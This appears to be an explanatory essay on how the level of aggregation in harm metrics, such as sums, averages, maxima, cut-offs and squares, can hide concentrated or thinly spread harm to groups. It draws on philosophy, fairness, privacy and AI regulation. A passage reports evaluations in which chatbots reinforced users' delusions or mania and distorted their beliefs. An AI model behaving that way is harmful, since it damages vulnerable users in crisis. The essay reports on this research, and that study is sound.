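# How the level of aggregation in harm metrics hides or reveals damage to groups

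## What a harm metric adds up

A harm metric is a rule that turns the harms of many people into one number or a few. Regulators apply such rules when they decide whether a practice does enough damage to forbid, economists use similar rules to measure poverty, and AI researchers have proposed including them in the objectives that AI systems maximise. Every harm metric discards information, and the information lost depends largely on the level of aggregation, which is the unit (person, group or whole population) at which the rule judges harm before combining the results. A large loss to a group can be trivial for each member, and severe losses to a few people can have little effect on an average. Two analysts using different levels of aggregation can therefore make correct calculations from the same records and still disagree about whether an action did serious damage.

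### Harm and its baseline

Harm here means the amount by which an action leaves someone below a stated baseline, and the baseline is usually what would have happened without the action. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put this into a formula. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how well it leaves the person, and compare the utility the person got with the utility that some default action would have brought:

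harm = max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

When nobody can know what the outcome of the default action would have been, they use a causal model of the situation to average this quantity over the possible outcomes.

The "max" keeps harm from falling below zero, so a gain never counts as negative harm. In their medical example, half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A rival treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%. But the first kills no one who would have lived without it, while the rival kills some patients who would have recovered untreated, and they make up 10% of all patients. The harm is therefore 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the rival, and subtracting losses from gains at the outset would hide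 this difference.

Those figures take "no treatment" as the baseline. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. They instead measure harm against a default utility, which in this example they set at the level of a cured patient. With that baseline, and a broader notion of what it is to cause a death, they find that the first treatment harms 16% of patients and the rival 20%. In a companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), they accept that people will disagree about the right default and treat this as a strength of the definition. Under it, a dispute about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain becomes a dispute about the baseline, which is a fair description of many real disputes. It also means that someone has to choose the baseline before aggregating harms, and no method of aggregation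 can correct a bad choice.

### From one person to a list

A harm metric is a function, H, that takes a list of individual harms, h1, h2, …, hN, one for each of the N people in a population, and returns a number. Many of the harms may be zero, and the function sometimes also takes a record of who belongs to which group. Putting the harms on one list assumes a common scale, on which one person's harm of 1 equals another's. Beckers and colleagues identify this as an assumption. It is still an assumption when the harms are sums of money, because the same loss hurts a poor person more than a rich one.

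A list of individual harms may leave out some damage. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, a legal analysis of AI regulation, distinguishes individual harm from collective harm, the sum of what a group's members suffer, and from societal harm, which goes beyond any such sum. A biased facial recognition system harms the people it misidentifies. On Smuha's account, it also damages everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including that of people the system never scans. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) similarly claims that when AI systems persistently misread the emotions of one demographic group, the consequences exceed the sum of the individual errors. A metric built on h1 to hN can include such effects only if someone translates them into losses for particular people, and Smuha doubts that this is always possible.

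A penalty term is a harm metric multiplied by a weight, λ, and subtracted from the objective that an AI system maximises:

objective = U − λ × H(h1, …, hN)

Richens and colleagues proposed this form for a single user, where U is the user's utility and λ is the agent's "harm aversion". U already counts the loss once, so the agent accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ units of benefit. At λ = 0, the agent is indifferent between harming and failing to benefit. For many people, Richens and colleagues sum the individual harms.

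The choice of H matters much more here than in a written report, where a reader can ask for the underlying figures. A system that maximises this objective treats two actions with the same U and H as equally good, however differently the harm is distributed. If H returns zero for some pattern of harm, raising λ does not help, because the weighted harm term remains zero.

### One total, two distributions

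Suppose a payment system affects 1,000,000 people, 100,000 of whom form a group, such as the residents of one region. The baseline is what each person would have had without the system. In case A, every member of the group loses 2 pounds. In case B, 20 members lose 10,000 pounds each and the other members lose nothing. Nobody outside the group loses anything in either case. The table applies six common rules to both cases. Amounts are in pounds, except in the last row, which is in squared pounds.

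| Rule | How to compute it | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add up all the harms | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Population mean | Divide the sum by 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Group mean | Divide the group's sum by 100,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | Take the largest single harm | 2 | 10,000 |
| Sum above a cut-off | Add only the part of each harm that exceeds 5 pounds | 0 | 199,900 |
| Sum of squares | Square each harm, then add | 400,000 | 2,000,000,000 |

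The sum and the two means do not distinguish the cases, since all three start from a total of 200,000 pounds and differ only in what they divide it by. As long as the population stays the same size, the population mean ranks any two actions as the sum does. The two differ in the impression they give readers, since 20 pence seems negligible and 200,000 pounds does not, and in how large a weight λ a designer needs before the penalty has any influence.

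Comparing the group mean with the population mean shows that the group bears ten times the average loss, which nobody could work out from an unlabelled list of harms. The other five rules give the same value when people swap their harms, a property that economists call anonymity. Beckers and colleagues use this comparison of means in a metric that sums everyone's harm and adds a fixed penalty if the average harm in some listed group exceeds the population's average by more than a set margin. The gap is 1.80 pounds in both cases, so the metric still gives A and B the same score. It gives them different scores only if the list includes very small groups, which Beckers and colleagues allow, because any five of the victims in case B have an average loss of 10,000 pounds.

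The maximum, the cut-off and the squares separate the cases, to varying degrees, because each transforms or selects individual harms before any averaging. One loss of 10,000 pounds counts as much as 5,000 losses of 2 pounds in a plain sum, but as much as 25 million of them in a sum of squares.

Economists have long had measures that let them choose how much weight to give larger losses. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) review a family of poverty measures they introduced 25 years earlier. Each measure takes every poor person's shortfall from the poverty line, as a fraction of that line, raises it to a chosen power and averages the results over the population. According to the World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a power of 0 gives the share of people below the line, a power of 1 gives the average gap, and a power of 2 gives extra weight to larger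 gaps. Very large powers approach a "Rawlsian" measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, in which the worst-off person dominates. Applied to the payment system, a power of 0 counts the people who lose anything, which is 100,000 in case A and 20 in case B. Case A is therefore far worse by that measure, the cases tie at a power of 1, and case B is worse at any higher power.

The level at which a rule operates matters only if the rule does more than add. A plain sum is the same whether the analyst adds people one by one or adds subtotals for each group, but a cut-off can give different results at different levels. A cut-off of 5 pounds per person removes all the harm in case A, while a cut-off of, say, 50,000 pounds on the group's total leaves an excess of 150,000 pounds in both cases.

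All of these figures depend on the baseline. If the baseline were an older payment system that already cost every member of the group 2 pounds, case A would contain no harm at any level of aggregation. Gains to people outside the group do not change the table, because the definition counts a gain as zero harm. If the new system also saved each of the 900,000 outsiders 1 pound, the population would be 700,000 pounds better off on balance, but every entry would stay the same.

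The table also assumes that the losses are known, but a designer choosing an action in advance has only probabilities. If case B is a lottery in which chance picks the 20 victims from the group, each member starts with a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing 10,000 pounds. That is an expected loss of 2 pounds, the same as each person's loss in case A. If the designer computes each person's expected harm first and then combines the results, even the maximum and the sum of squares give both cases the values in the case A column. To distinguish the cases, the designer has to apply the rule to each possible outcome first and then average over outcomes.

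Beckers and colleagues discuss the related worry that people feel very differently about a policy that is certain to harm one person and a policy that spreads the same expected harm over everyone as a small risk. One remedy they consider, from decision theory, is to replace each probability with a weight that may be larger or smaller. This fits some of people's reactions to risk, but it doesn't settle which reactions a metric ought to copy. Beckers and colleagues note that people inflate small probabilities in some settings and ignore them in others.

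### Two ways to miss the damage

A per-person rule can miss a thinly spread harm. In case A of the table, the group is 200,000 pounds poorer, but nobody lost more than 2 pounds, so the sum above the cut-off is zero. Whether a particular rule misses such a harm depends on how it treats small amounts. An average can hide a concentrated harm. In case B, twenty people may have lost their savings, but the average loss is 20 pence across the population and 2 pounds across the group, the same as if each member of the group had paid a 2-pound fee.

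Existing law contains rules of both kinds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, interpret the Act's ban on manipulative AI techniques that cause "significant harm". The harm may fall on persons or groups, but the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. On a natural reading, a loss of 2 pounds a head fails that test however many people bear it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (1980), took the opposite position in its policy statement on unfair business practices. The main text excludes trivial harms, but a footnote says an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", so Case A could qualify.

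The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most capable AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The first measure counts people, but only those killed or seriously injured. The second adds up money, so half a billion losses of 2 dollars count as much as a thousand losses of a million dollars. Both measures are limited to a single incident, so they exclude harm that builds up over many separate incidents. *Collective Societal Risks*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), similarly argues that European rules miss gradual, cumulative and diffuse effects because they focus on individual harm and identifiable incidents.

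These drafting choices reflect four positions on what a harm metric should do. Some philosophers would judge each person's harm separately and not let the number of people harmed make up for severity, which makes case B much worse. Those who add harm across everyone hold that the two cases are equally bad, provided every pound lost counts the same. Those who compare groups look first at the gap between 2 pounds and 20 pence, which is the same in both cases. Under partial aggregation, smaller harms may add up against a larger one only if they are serious enough relative to it, so it is doubtful whether the 2-pound losses in case A could ever outweigh a single loss of 10,000 pounds.

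## The case for judging harm person by person

The case for judging harm person by person begins with the observation that only individuals suffer, and each of them suffers only their own share. The average loss of 20 pence in case B doesn't describe what happened to the twenty people who each lost 10,000 pounds. Totals have the same problem, since nobody in case A has to cope with a loss of 200,000 pounds.

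Someone can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the pain and the benefit fall to the same person. When the pain falls to one person and the benefit to others, there is nobody for whom the exchange was worthwhile. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, counts Rawls, Robert Nozick, Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon among those wary of adding up harms across people. They object above all when trivial harms to many would outweigh a grave harm to one.

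Someone who adds up harms can agree that nobody experiences the sum and still hold that it measures how much suffering there is. The argument against totals therefore needs the further premise that a policy must be justifiable to each person it burdens. Steuwer, drawing on Nagel, describes the aim as a kind of unanimity among people who want common principles but who each keep their own point of view. Someone who has lost 10,000 pounds may be told that others gained more, but those gains are part of other people's lives, and it is hard to see why that person should have to accept them as a justification.

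### Comparing complaints one by one

Scanlon built a moral theory called contractualism on this premise in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, identifies the two restrictions that prevent the theory from adding up complaints across people. A complaint against a principle counts only if an individual can make it on their own behalf, and people weigh complaints in pairs, regardless of how many others share them.

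One policy is better than another, then, if the most serious complaint any one person has against it is milder. This is the "maximum" rule from the earlier table, and under it case A would still be better than case B if ten million people had lost 2 pounds each.

In Scanlon's best-known example, a man called Jones is trapped under live transmission wires, in severe pain but in no danger of lasting injury. Rescuers can free him now by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for twenty minutes, or wait an hour until the match ends. Hundreds of millions of people are watching. Scanlon concludes that the rescuers must free Jones at once, however large the audience. A rule that sums harms at any fixed exchange rate between pain and lost enjoyment gives the opposite answer once enough people are watching.

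The viewers do lose something, so the theory requires a justification to them too. Steuwer gives one for a similar choice, between saving a life and curing any number of headaches. Nobody may leave a stranger to die in order to avoid their own mild headache. A third party has even less reason to favour the headache sufferer, so the sufferer cannot object when the third party saves the stranger.

In the pure form of this comparison, a policy that ruins twenty people is no worse than one that ruins a single person, because the worst complaint is the same. But most of these philosophers want numbers to count when the harms are equal. One remedy is to match claims against each other. If rescuers can save either A or both B and C from the same harm, A's claim balances B's, and C's unmatched claim decides the choice. Steuwer compares this to pairing off the members of two sets to find the larger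 one without counting. A designer could sort each list of harms from largest to smallest and compare the lists entry by entry. Compared with a policy that costs one person 10,000 pounds, case B ties on the first entry and does worse on the second. Matching is much harder when the harms differ in size, and partial aggregation is an attempt to handle those cases.

### The people in a small percentage

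Averages are especially likely to hide victims when a product has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

Although these rates are small, they represent many people when multiplied by the number of users. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, noted at the time that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put that number at 800 million a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put it at more than 900 million in February 2026, and its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put it at more than one billion in September. The last two columns below assume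 that the rates of October 2025 still held.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | 800 million users | 900 million users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,350,000 | 1,500,000 |

Some users show both signs, so adding the two rows would count them twice. OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false positives and that small changes in method can change such low rates considerably.

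A rate can also fall without anyone being better off. If 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania both before and after the user base grew from 800 million to a billion, the share would drop from 0.07% to 0.056%. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per user or per message. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, compared with 0.07% of users, because people in crisis, like other users, send many messages that show no such signs.

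These head counts don't measure how many people the chatbot harmed, because many of them would have been in crisis without it and some may have found help through it. Harm also depends heavily on how the model responds. Transluce, an independent evaluator, tested 77 model variants in August 2026 in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for a few older ones such as GPT-4o. Multiplying the head counts by these percentages would be a mistake, since Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases. But the head counts show how many people a change in the model's behaviour could affect, which the percentages hide.

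*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, came closer to measuring the chatbot's own contribution. It used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could leave users with distorted beliefs or lead them to hand over value judgments and personal decisions. By Anthropic's account, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Those roughly 1,150 conversations may have come from 1,150 people or from a much smaller number who kept coming back.

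Judging harm by the person means adding it up over many conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that single instances may look innocuous while repeated ones compound, as people act on distorted beliefs and end up in situations shaped by them. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Judging each conversation separately can miss harm to a person, just as a per-person cut-off can miss harm spread thinly across a group.

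### When the harm is only a risk

Jones's rescuers know who is in pain and what will happen if they wait. Policymakers rarely know that much, and Fried argues that the comparison of complaints fails without that knowledge. Almost any useful activity, from driving to building a bridge, puts somebody at risk of serious injury. The theory therefore has to specify what people know about their own fate when they make their complaints.

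Fried gives the example of a flu vaccine that kills one in every million people who receive it. In a programme that vaccinates 10 million people, it is expected to kill ten. If people judge the programme *ex ante*, knowing only their chances, each weighs a one-in-a-million risk of death against protection from flu, and most will probably accept. But when risks are spread fairly evenly and people's preferences are fairly ordinary, the policy that gives each person the best prospects is roughly the policy with the best expected total, so judging policies *ex ante* brings aggregation back indirectly.

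The alternative is to judge *ex post*, as if each person could foresee how things turn out. Ten people would then know that the vaccine will kill them. If the flu is so mild that nobody would have died of it, their complaints are stronger than anyone else's and they can veto the programme. By the same reasoning, somebody can veto nearly everything, which the philosopher John Broome called "moral gridlock". Fried reads Scanlon as committed to the *ex post* view, and thinks that contractualists escape gridlock only by slipping into the *ex ante* view when the victims are still unknown.

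Scanlon's treatment of a second case seems to support this. He would allow a company that takes adequate precautions to build new transmission towers to improve television reception, even though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. He argues that failing to prevent an accident differs from withholding aid from someone who needs it. Fried suspects that the real difference is between a certain harm and an uncertain one, and doubts that this can matter so much morally. If a planner builds enough towers, some injuries are statistically certain.

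The distinction still has some merit. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a town that lets its ambulance speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm accepts that policy because it improves everyone's chances. But Kamm denies that the town may commit the driver in advance not to brake for a pedestrian who is actually in the road, even if the five patients would die as a result of braking, because by then the policy is no longer in that pedestrian's interest. Many people share this intuition. Fried objects that it makes the right principle depend on when somebody happens to ask the question, and that the person who wants to back out is the same person who agreed to the policy beforehand.

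A harm metric can apply the rule to each person's expected harm or to each possible outcome, which is the choice that the lottery version of case B raised. Fried's objection shows that the worst loss in any possible outcome cannot serve as an absolute veto. The objection is weaker where risks are uneven and somebody knows who faces the higher ones. Fried grants that giving a veto to people who face disproportionate expected harm would be a meaningful and desirable alternative to ordinary aggregation, but thinks such cases are uncommon because we seldom know who those people are. Chatbots may be an exception. A company whose software detects signs of psychosis in a conversation has some evidence that this user faces a much higher risk than the average user does. That user has a strong complaint even *ex ante*, even though the average risk is low.

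### Treating similar people similarly

Computer scientists have turned the concern for each individual into formal guarantees. Unlike an average, such a guarantee must hold for every person, or for every pair of people, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for a single violation.

One such guarantee is individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed for systems that sort people, such as those that decide who sees which credit offer. The system, M, gives each person x a set of probabilities over outcomes, M(x). A distance, d(x, y), records how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and a second distance, D, records how differently the system treats them. The requirement is that, for every pair of people,

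D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It means the difference in treatment cannot exceed the difference between the people. With only two outcomes, D can be the gap between the two people's probabilities of getting a given outcome. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 60% chance of seeing the better offer, the other's chance must lie between 55% and 65%.

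Dwork and colleagues explain why equal group averages are not an adequate substitute for individual fairness. A firm could interview minority candidates at the same rate as everyone else but deliberately invite the weakest of them, perhaps to build a case against hiring from that group later. Strong minority candidates who were not invited would have a legitimate complaint even though the group averages matched. Individual fairness rules this out because it requires the firm to treat equally strong candidates alike.

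This approach depends on the distance d. Dwork and colleagues call justifying it one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it and that it should be public. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives an example from medical prediction, in which a young, obese person and an old, fit one have very different attributes but may have a similar risk of stroke. Calculations on the raw attributes will not reveal that similarity, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

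Even with a perfect distance, the condition limits only differences in treatment, so a system that treats everybody equally badly satisfies it. Ruling that out would require another condition, such as a minimum level of welfare for each person. The condition also permits large harms to groups. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, scaled here to 1,000 people, 100 people belong to a minority and 900 do not. The distance tracks credit scores and divides everyone into two clusters that are far apart. The low-score cluster contains 90 members of the minority and 90 other people. A lender who dislikes the minority can replace the ordinary offer to that cluster with a hostile message designed to drive customers away. The lender then loses 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else, while still treating similar people identically.

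Dwork and colleagues also prove that such a gap is at most the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make it look like the other. If the clusters in this example are a distance of 1 apart and people within a cluster are practically identical, the earthmover distance is 0.8, and the lender's gap of 80 percentage points equals the limit. Individual fairness guarantees near-equal treatment of two groups only when they are already similar by the chosen distance.

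### What one person's data can change

Differential privacy is a guarantee for people whose records are in a database. It requires that the published results be almost equally likely whether or not any particular person's record is included. Formally, a randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases x and y that differ by one person's record, and for any result a,

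Pr[M(x) = a] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) = a]

A smaller ε (epsilon) makes the guarantee stricter. At ε = 0.01, e^ε is about 1.01, so adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by only about 1%. Someone who reads the result can therefore learn almost nothing about whether that person's record was in the database. Dwork and colleagues show that this guarantee is a special case of their fairness condition, in which databases take the place of people and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of records that differ.

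The limit on that distance grows with every record. For k people it is kε, so the probability of a result can change by a factor of up to e^(kε). With ε = 0.01, including one person's record in the database can change the probability by at most about 1%, but including the records of a group of 1,000 people can change it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital publishes the number of its patients who smoke and adds random noise to protect them. For ε = 0.01, the standard method (the Laplace mechanism) adds noise with an average size of 100. This hides the effect of any one patient, who changes the count by only 1. But a group of 1,000 smokers changes it by 1,000, which is ten times the typical noise and easy to see. For some published values, this method reaches the full factor of 22,000.

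The hospital would normally want that difference to be visible, because the point of publishing is to tell people about groups. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), a textbook by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, gives the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads the study and raises a smoker's premiums. Differential privacy does not count this loss, because its baseline is the same study without the smoker's record, and the premiums would have risen in that case too. But every smoker with the insurer now pays more than they would have if there had been no study.

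Dwork and Roth defend that choice of baseline. Their guarantee limits the harm that comes from taking part, so that nobody has to fear contributing a record, and the harm here comes from a general fact about smoking. A guarantee against revealing general facts would end medical research, including research that helps smokers, who may quit once they know the risk. This seems right as an account of privacy, but it also means that a low ε is no evidence that a group is safe. Any one smoker could have withdrawn without changing the finding, but if all of them had withdrawn, there would have been no finding and no increase in premiums. The losses that each smoker suffered by taking part therefore add up to roughly zero, however much the smokers paid in total. A smaller ε would protect smokers as a group only by adding so much noise that the study could no longer detect the link with cancer.

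## The case for adding small harms across everyone

With many harms, as with the smokers' higher premiums, each contribution or each victim's share looks too small to matter, but the total is large. People who want to add small harms across everyone argue that a rule that scores every small harm at zero must also score the total at zero, and that this is a mistake in both arithmetic and ethics.

### The Harmless Torturers

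The best-known argument for this view uses an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turns a switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel any single turn, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. The torturers then become what Parfit calls the Harmless Torturers, who each press a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each victim's switch still turns a thousand times, so the victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

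Anyone who ignores effects too small to notice has to say that no Harmless Torturer acts wrongly, although a thousand people are in agony. Parfit finds this absurd, and lists the belief that such effects don't matter among five mistakes in "moral mathematics". He thinks ignoring effects that people notice but regard as trivial is an equally serious mistake. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time, but might delay a hundred other people by twenty seconds each, or a thousand people by two seconds each. Either way, the others lose 2,000 seconds in total, about 33 minutes. Most drivers would dismiss a two-second delay, but if most people drive, everybody loses a lot of time every day.

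Parfit suggests that common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who did great harm did it to particular people, who then had reason to complain. People can now do great harm by slightly affecting thousands or millions of others, none of whom has grounds for a serious complaint. This is a difficulty for Scanlon's method of comparing complaints one by one, because a driver who would lose ten minutes by taking the bus has a stronger complaint than anyone the car delays by two seconds. Scanlon can reply that his theory applies to general principles, and that a principle letting everyone drive delays each commuter by far more than two seconds. But this reply works only when the same people suffer many of the small harms.

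Parfit offered two explanations of what the Harmless Torturers do wrong. The first is that each torturer imposes a large total amount of suffering, spread in tiny amounts across a thousand people. The second is that each belongs to a group whose members together inflict agony. In 1984 he recommended the second as less controversial because of another case, in which a single torturer finds the victims already in pain from natural causes. This torturer presses the button once, knowing that nobody will feel the difference. Many people think this isn't wrong. If they are right, the total effect of one press can't explain why the Harmless Torturers act wrongly.

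Four years later he changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) concludes that "we never need to appeal" to what groups together do. He imagines a torturer offering his nephew a turn on the machine. The uncle says that nobody else is working that day and that lightning has half-primed the machines. If the uncle is lying and other torturers primed them, pressing the button does exactly the same thing to the victims. Parfit can't see how the objection to pressing it could depend on which story is true.

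He also doubts that the appeal to groups is enough by itself. To decide who belongs to a harmful group, one has to ask whose acts have effects, so the appeal still depends on judging single acts. Dividing the total harm equally among the members works only when every act adds the same amount. In another of his examples, people fill a water cart for wounded men in the desert. Someone who adds a pint to a full cart only makes it overflow, so it would be wrong to give that person an equal share of the credit. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, shows how such shares can mislead. If a group will save 100 lives with or without you, and you could save ten other people on your own, joining the group earns you a "share" of the hundred but leaves the ten to die.

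This favours the usual baseline for harm, which compares each action with what would have happened without it. That baseline has a well-known weakness when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. If two gunmen independently shoot and kill the same person at the same moment, neither leaves the victim worse off than the other's shot alone would have. A harm metric applied to each gunman separately therefore returns zero, even though the victim was murdered. Parfit accepts that neither man harmed the victim in this sense, but holds each responsible for what he had reason to expect his shot to do.

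In the 1988 draft, Parfit calls the old and new torture regimes a "Glover Pair", after the philosopher Jonathan Glover. He claims that it makes no moral difference whether each person's act affects one victim greatly or many victims slightly, if the total effects are the same. When an act has small effects on many people, he recommends imagining the whole effect falling on one of them as a practical test. The driver would picture holding up one stranger for 33 minutes.

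The test goes further than the torture example supports. In that example, the same thousand people end up in agony under both regimes, and Parfit says in a footnote that he is assuming the same resulting distribution. In the payment system, the distribution differs between Cases A and B. *Defence Against Parfit’s Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) describes a case in which the harm is spread more widely. A thousand "Inflictors" each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand people, but no two of them share a victim. A million people therefore feel a very slight pain for eight hours, and nobody is in agony. McMahan thinks this is wrong, but much less wrong than torture. Even if each Inflictor had five thousand victims, and so caused five times as much total suffering as a Harmless Torturer, McMahan would find it hard to believe that the Inflictor's act was as bad. McMahan thinks the Harmless Torturers'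 acts are so wrong partly because each adds to a very great harm that one person suffers.

A metric can match this judgment if it adds up all the harm each person suffers before applying a square or a cut-off. If each shock counts as 1, each of the torturers' thousand victims suffers 1,000 and each of the Inflictors' million victims suffers 1, so both totals are a million. Squaring each person's total gives a billion for the torturers and a million for the Inflictors. Squaring each shock separately instead gives a million for both, and a cut-off that ignores any shock of size 1 or less gives zero for both.

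The Harmless Torturers case is thus a very good argument against judging each small effect separately, but a weaker one for adding harms across people. Someone who cares only about the worst-off individual can also condemn the torturers by adding up that individual's pains. The case for adding across people depends more on the Inflictors and on case A, where nobody's total is large. A rule with a per-person cut-off could permit giving a million people eight hours of slight pain for no reason, which is hard to accept even for someone who agrees with McMahan that torture is worse.

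### Whether each act makes a difference

A penalty on a single action depends on how much harm that action adds, so if one small contribution adds exactly nothing, the penalty will be zero. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, starts with harms that occur in batches. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering another order and so causing 25 more birds to suffer. The expected harm is 25 × 1/25, or one chicken's suffering, which is the same as if the butcher ordered the birds singly. The customer doesn't need to know the crate size because it cancels out.

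The argument depends on the customer not knowing the day's sales. Someone who knew that other people would buy exactly 66 chickens would know that a 67th made no difference. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) describes a similar case in which walkers try to feed two starving hikers from a vending machine. Granola bars cost four dollars and the machine gives no change. One walker has a five-dollar bill, another a ten-dollar bill and a third only a quarter. The first two can put in 0, 5, 10 or 15 dollars between them, and another 25 cents would not buy an extra bar in any of these cases. But if the third walker did not know how much money was already in the machine, the quarter would have about a 1 in 16 chance of releasing a four-dollar bar, and an expected value of 25 cents' worth of food.

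Pain is a harder case, because no single turn of the switch seems to cross a threshold. Kagan proposes asking the victim "are you in pain?" at every setting. The victim says no at the start and yes at the end, so the answer must change somewhere, and Kagan infers that one setting must feel different from the one before. Nefsky disputed this inference in 2011, and Spiekermann agrees in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014) that it fails. A victim can report without contradiction that a setting feels just like the last one and that it has begun to hurt. Setting 400 may feel the same as 401, and 401 the same as 402, although 400 and 402 feel different.

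On Spiekermann's view, it may be that no single torturer causes a difference the victim can feel, while two or more together do. Spiekermann would count an act as harmful if it could combine with other people's still undecided acts to make a perceptible difference. It follows that a torturer who arrives after 999 colleagues have pressed their buttons may permissibly press the last one. Parfit thought that pressing it would be wrong.

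Nefsky argues instead that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference by itself. The act must be capable of helping, because Nefsky rejects the idea that people have a reason to contribute just to take part. In Nefsky's version of the water cart, ten thousand people each have a pint that would give ten thousand thirsty men one extra drop apiece. If taking part were all that mattered, everyone could do their duty by pouring in a single drop instead of the pint, which would leave the men thirsty.

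Nefsky's critics deny that there is a gap to fill. In the blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Richard Yetter Chappell argues that these stories always misdescribe the facts. Either many contributions each make a very small difference, or a few of them trigger a large one, and the expected harm is much the same. In a later post, *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell calls treating a tiny chance as no chance at all "rounding to zero". Chappell also distinguishes how a pain feels from what the sufferer believes about it. A pain may get slightly worse without the sufferer realising, if only because nobody remembers the previous sensation in every detail. The thousand turns take each victim from mild pain to agony, so the average turn adds a thousandth of the increase. Each button affects a thousand victims, so pressing it adds, on average, as much pain as fully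 torturing one person, as Chappell points out.

Elga's *Against the no-difference argument* (2023) gives a short proof that avoids most of this dispute. Suppose a machine has levels from 0 (painless) to 1,000 (horrible), and the victim can't tell neighbouring levels apart. Someone draws a number from 1 to 1,000 at random. Under the first plan, the machine runs one level below that number, and under the second it runs at that number. The level under the second plan is always one higher. If one extra level never makes the victim worse off, neither does choosing the second plan, so that choice ought to be permissible.

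But both plans give the victim the same chance of each pain level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that the second plan replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no pain with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst pain, so it is plainly worse for the victim. Therefore, either some single step makes the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even though it is certain to leave nobody worse off. In both cases, "my turn of the switch made no difference" fails as an excuse.

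Elga's argument is hard to refute, but its scope is narrow. It doesn't show which step does the harm or how large the harm of one step is, and it doesn't address the separate worry that an act's chance of making a difference may be too small to count. To estimate the harm of one step, a designer needs a figure for the total effect and some idea of how that effect varies with the number of contributions.

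*Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) proposes a way to get such figures. Shrader-Frechette agrees with Parfit that people shouldn't ignore tiny effects on large numbers, but thinks his arguments depend on examples that are too tidy. Parfit uses pain as the model for all harm, although a chemical can injure people who feel nothing. He also stipulates who else is contributing, which people in real cases seldom know. Polluters can exploit this uncertainty by saying that the other exposures needed to cause an injury probably never happened. About 400,000 American servicemen were near nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. By Shrader-Frechette's account, the courts had awarded benefits to only ten, because claimants couldn't prove that all the necessary exposures had occurred.

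Shrader-Frechette would instead count any increase in risk as a harm and attribute it to the act that caused it. A small dose of a toxic substance may cause no symptoms but still bring a person closer to illness. Counting risk makes the effect of a single act measurable in principle, even when nobody can say which case of cancer it caused. Some small contributions are already easy to price. Spiekermann notes that flying from London to New York emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per passenger, and puts the resulting damage at tens of dollars. A metric based on money, volts or tonnes can count a contribution before a victim notices anything, but it needs a defensible way to convert those units into harm.

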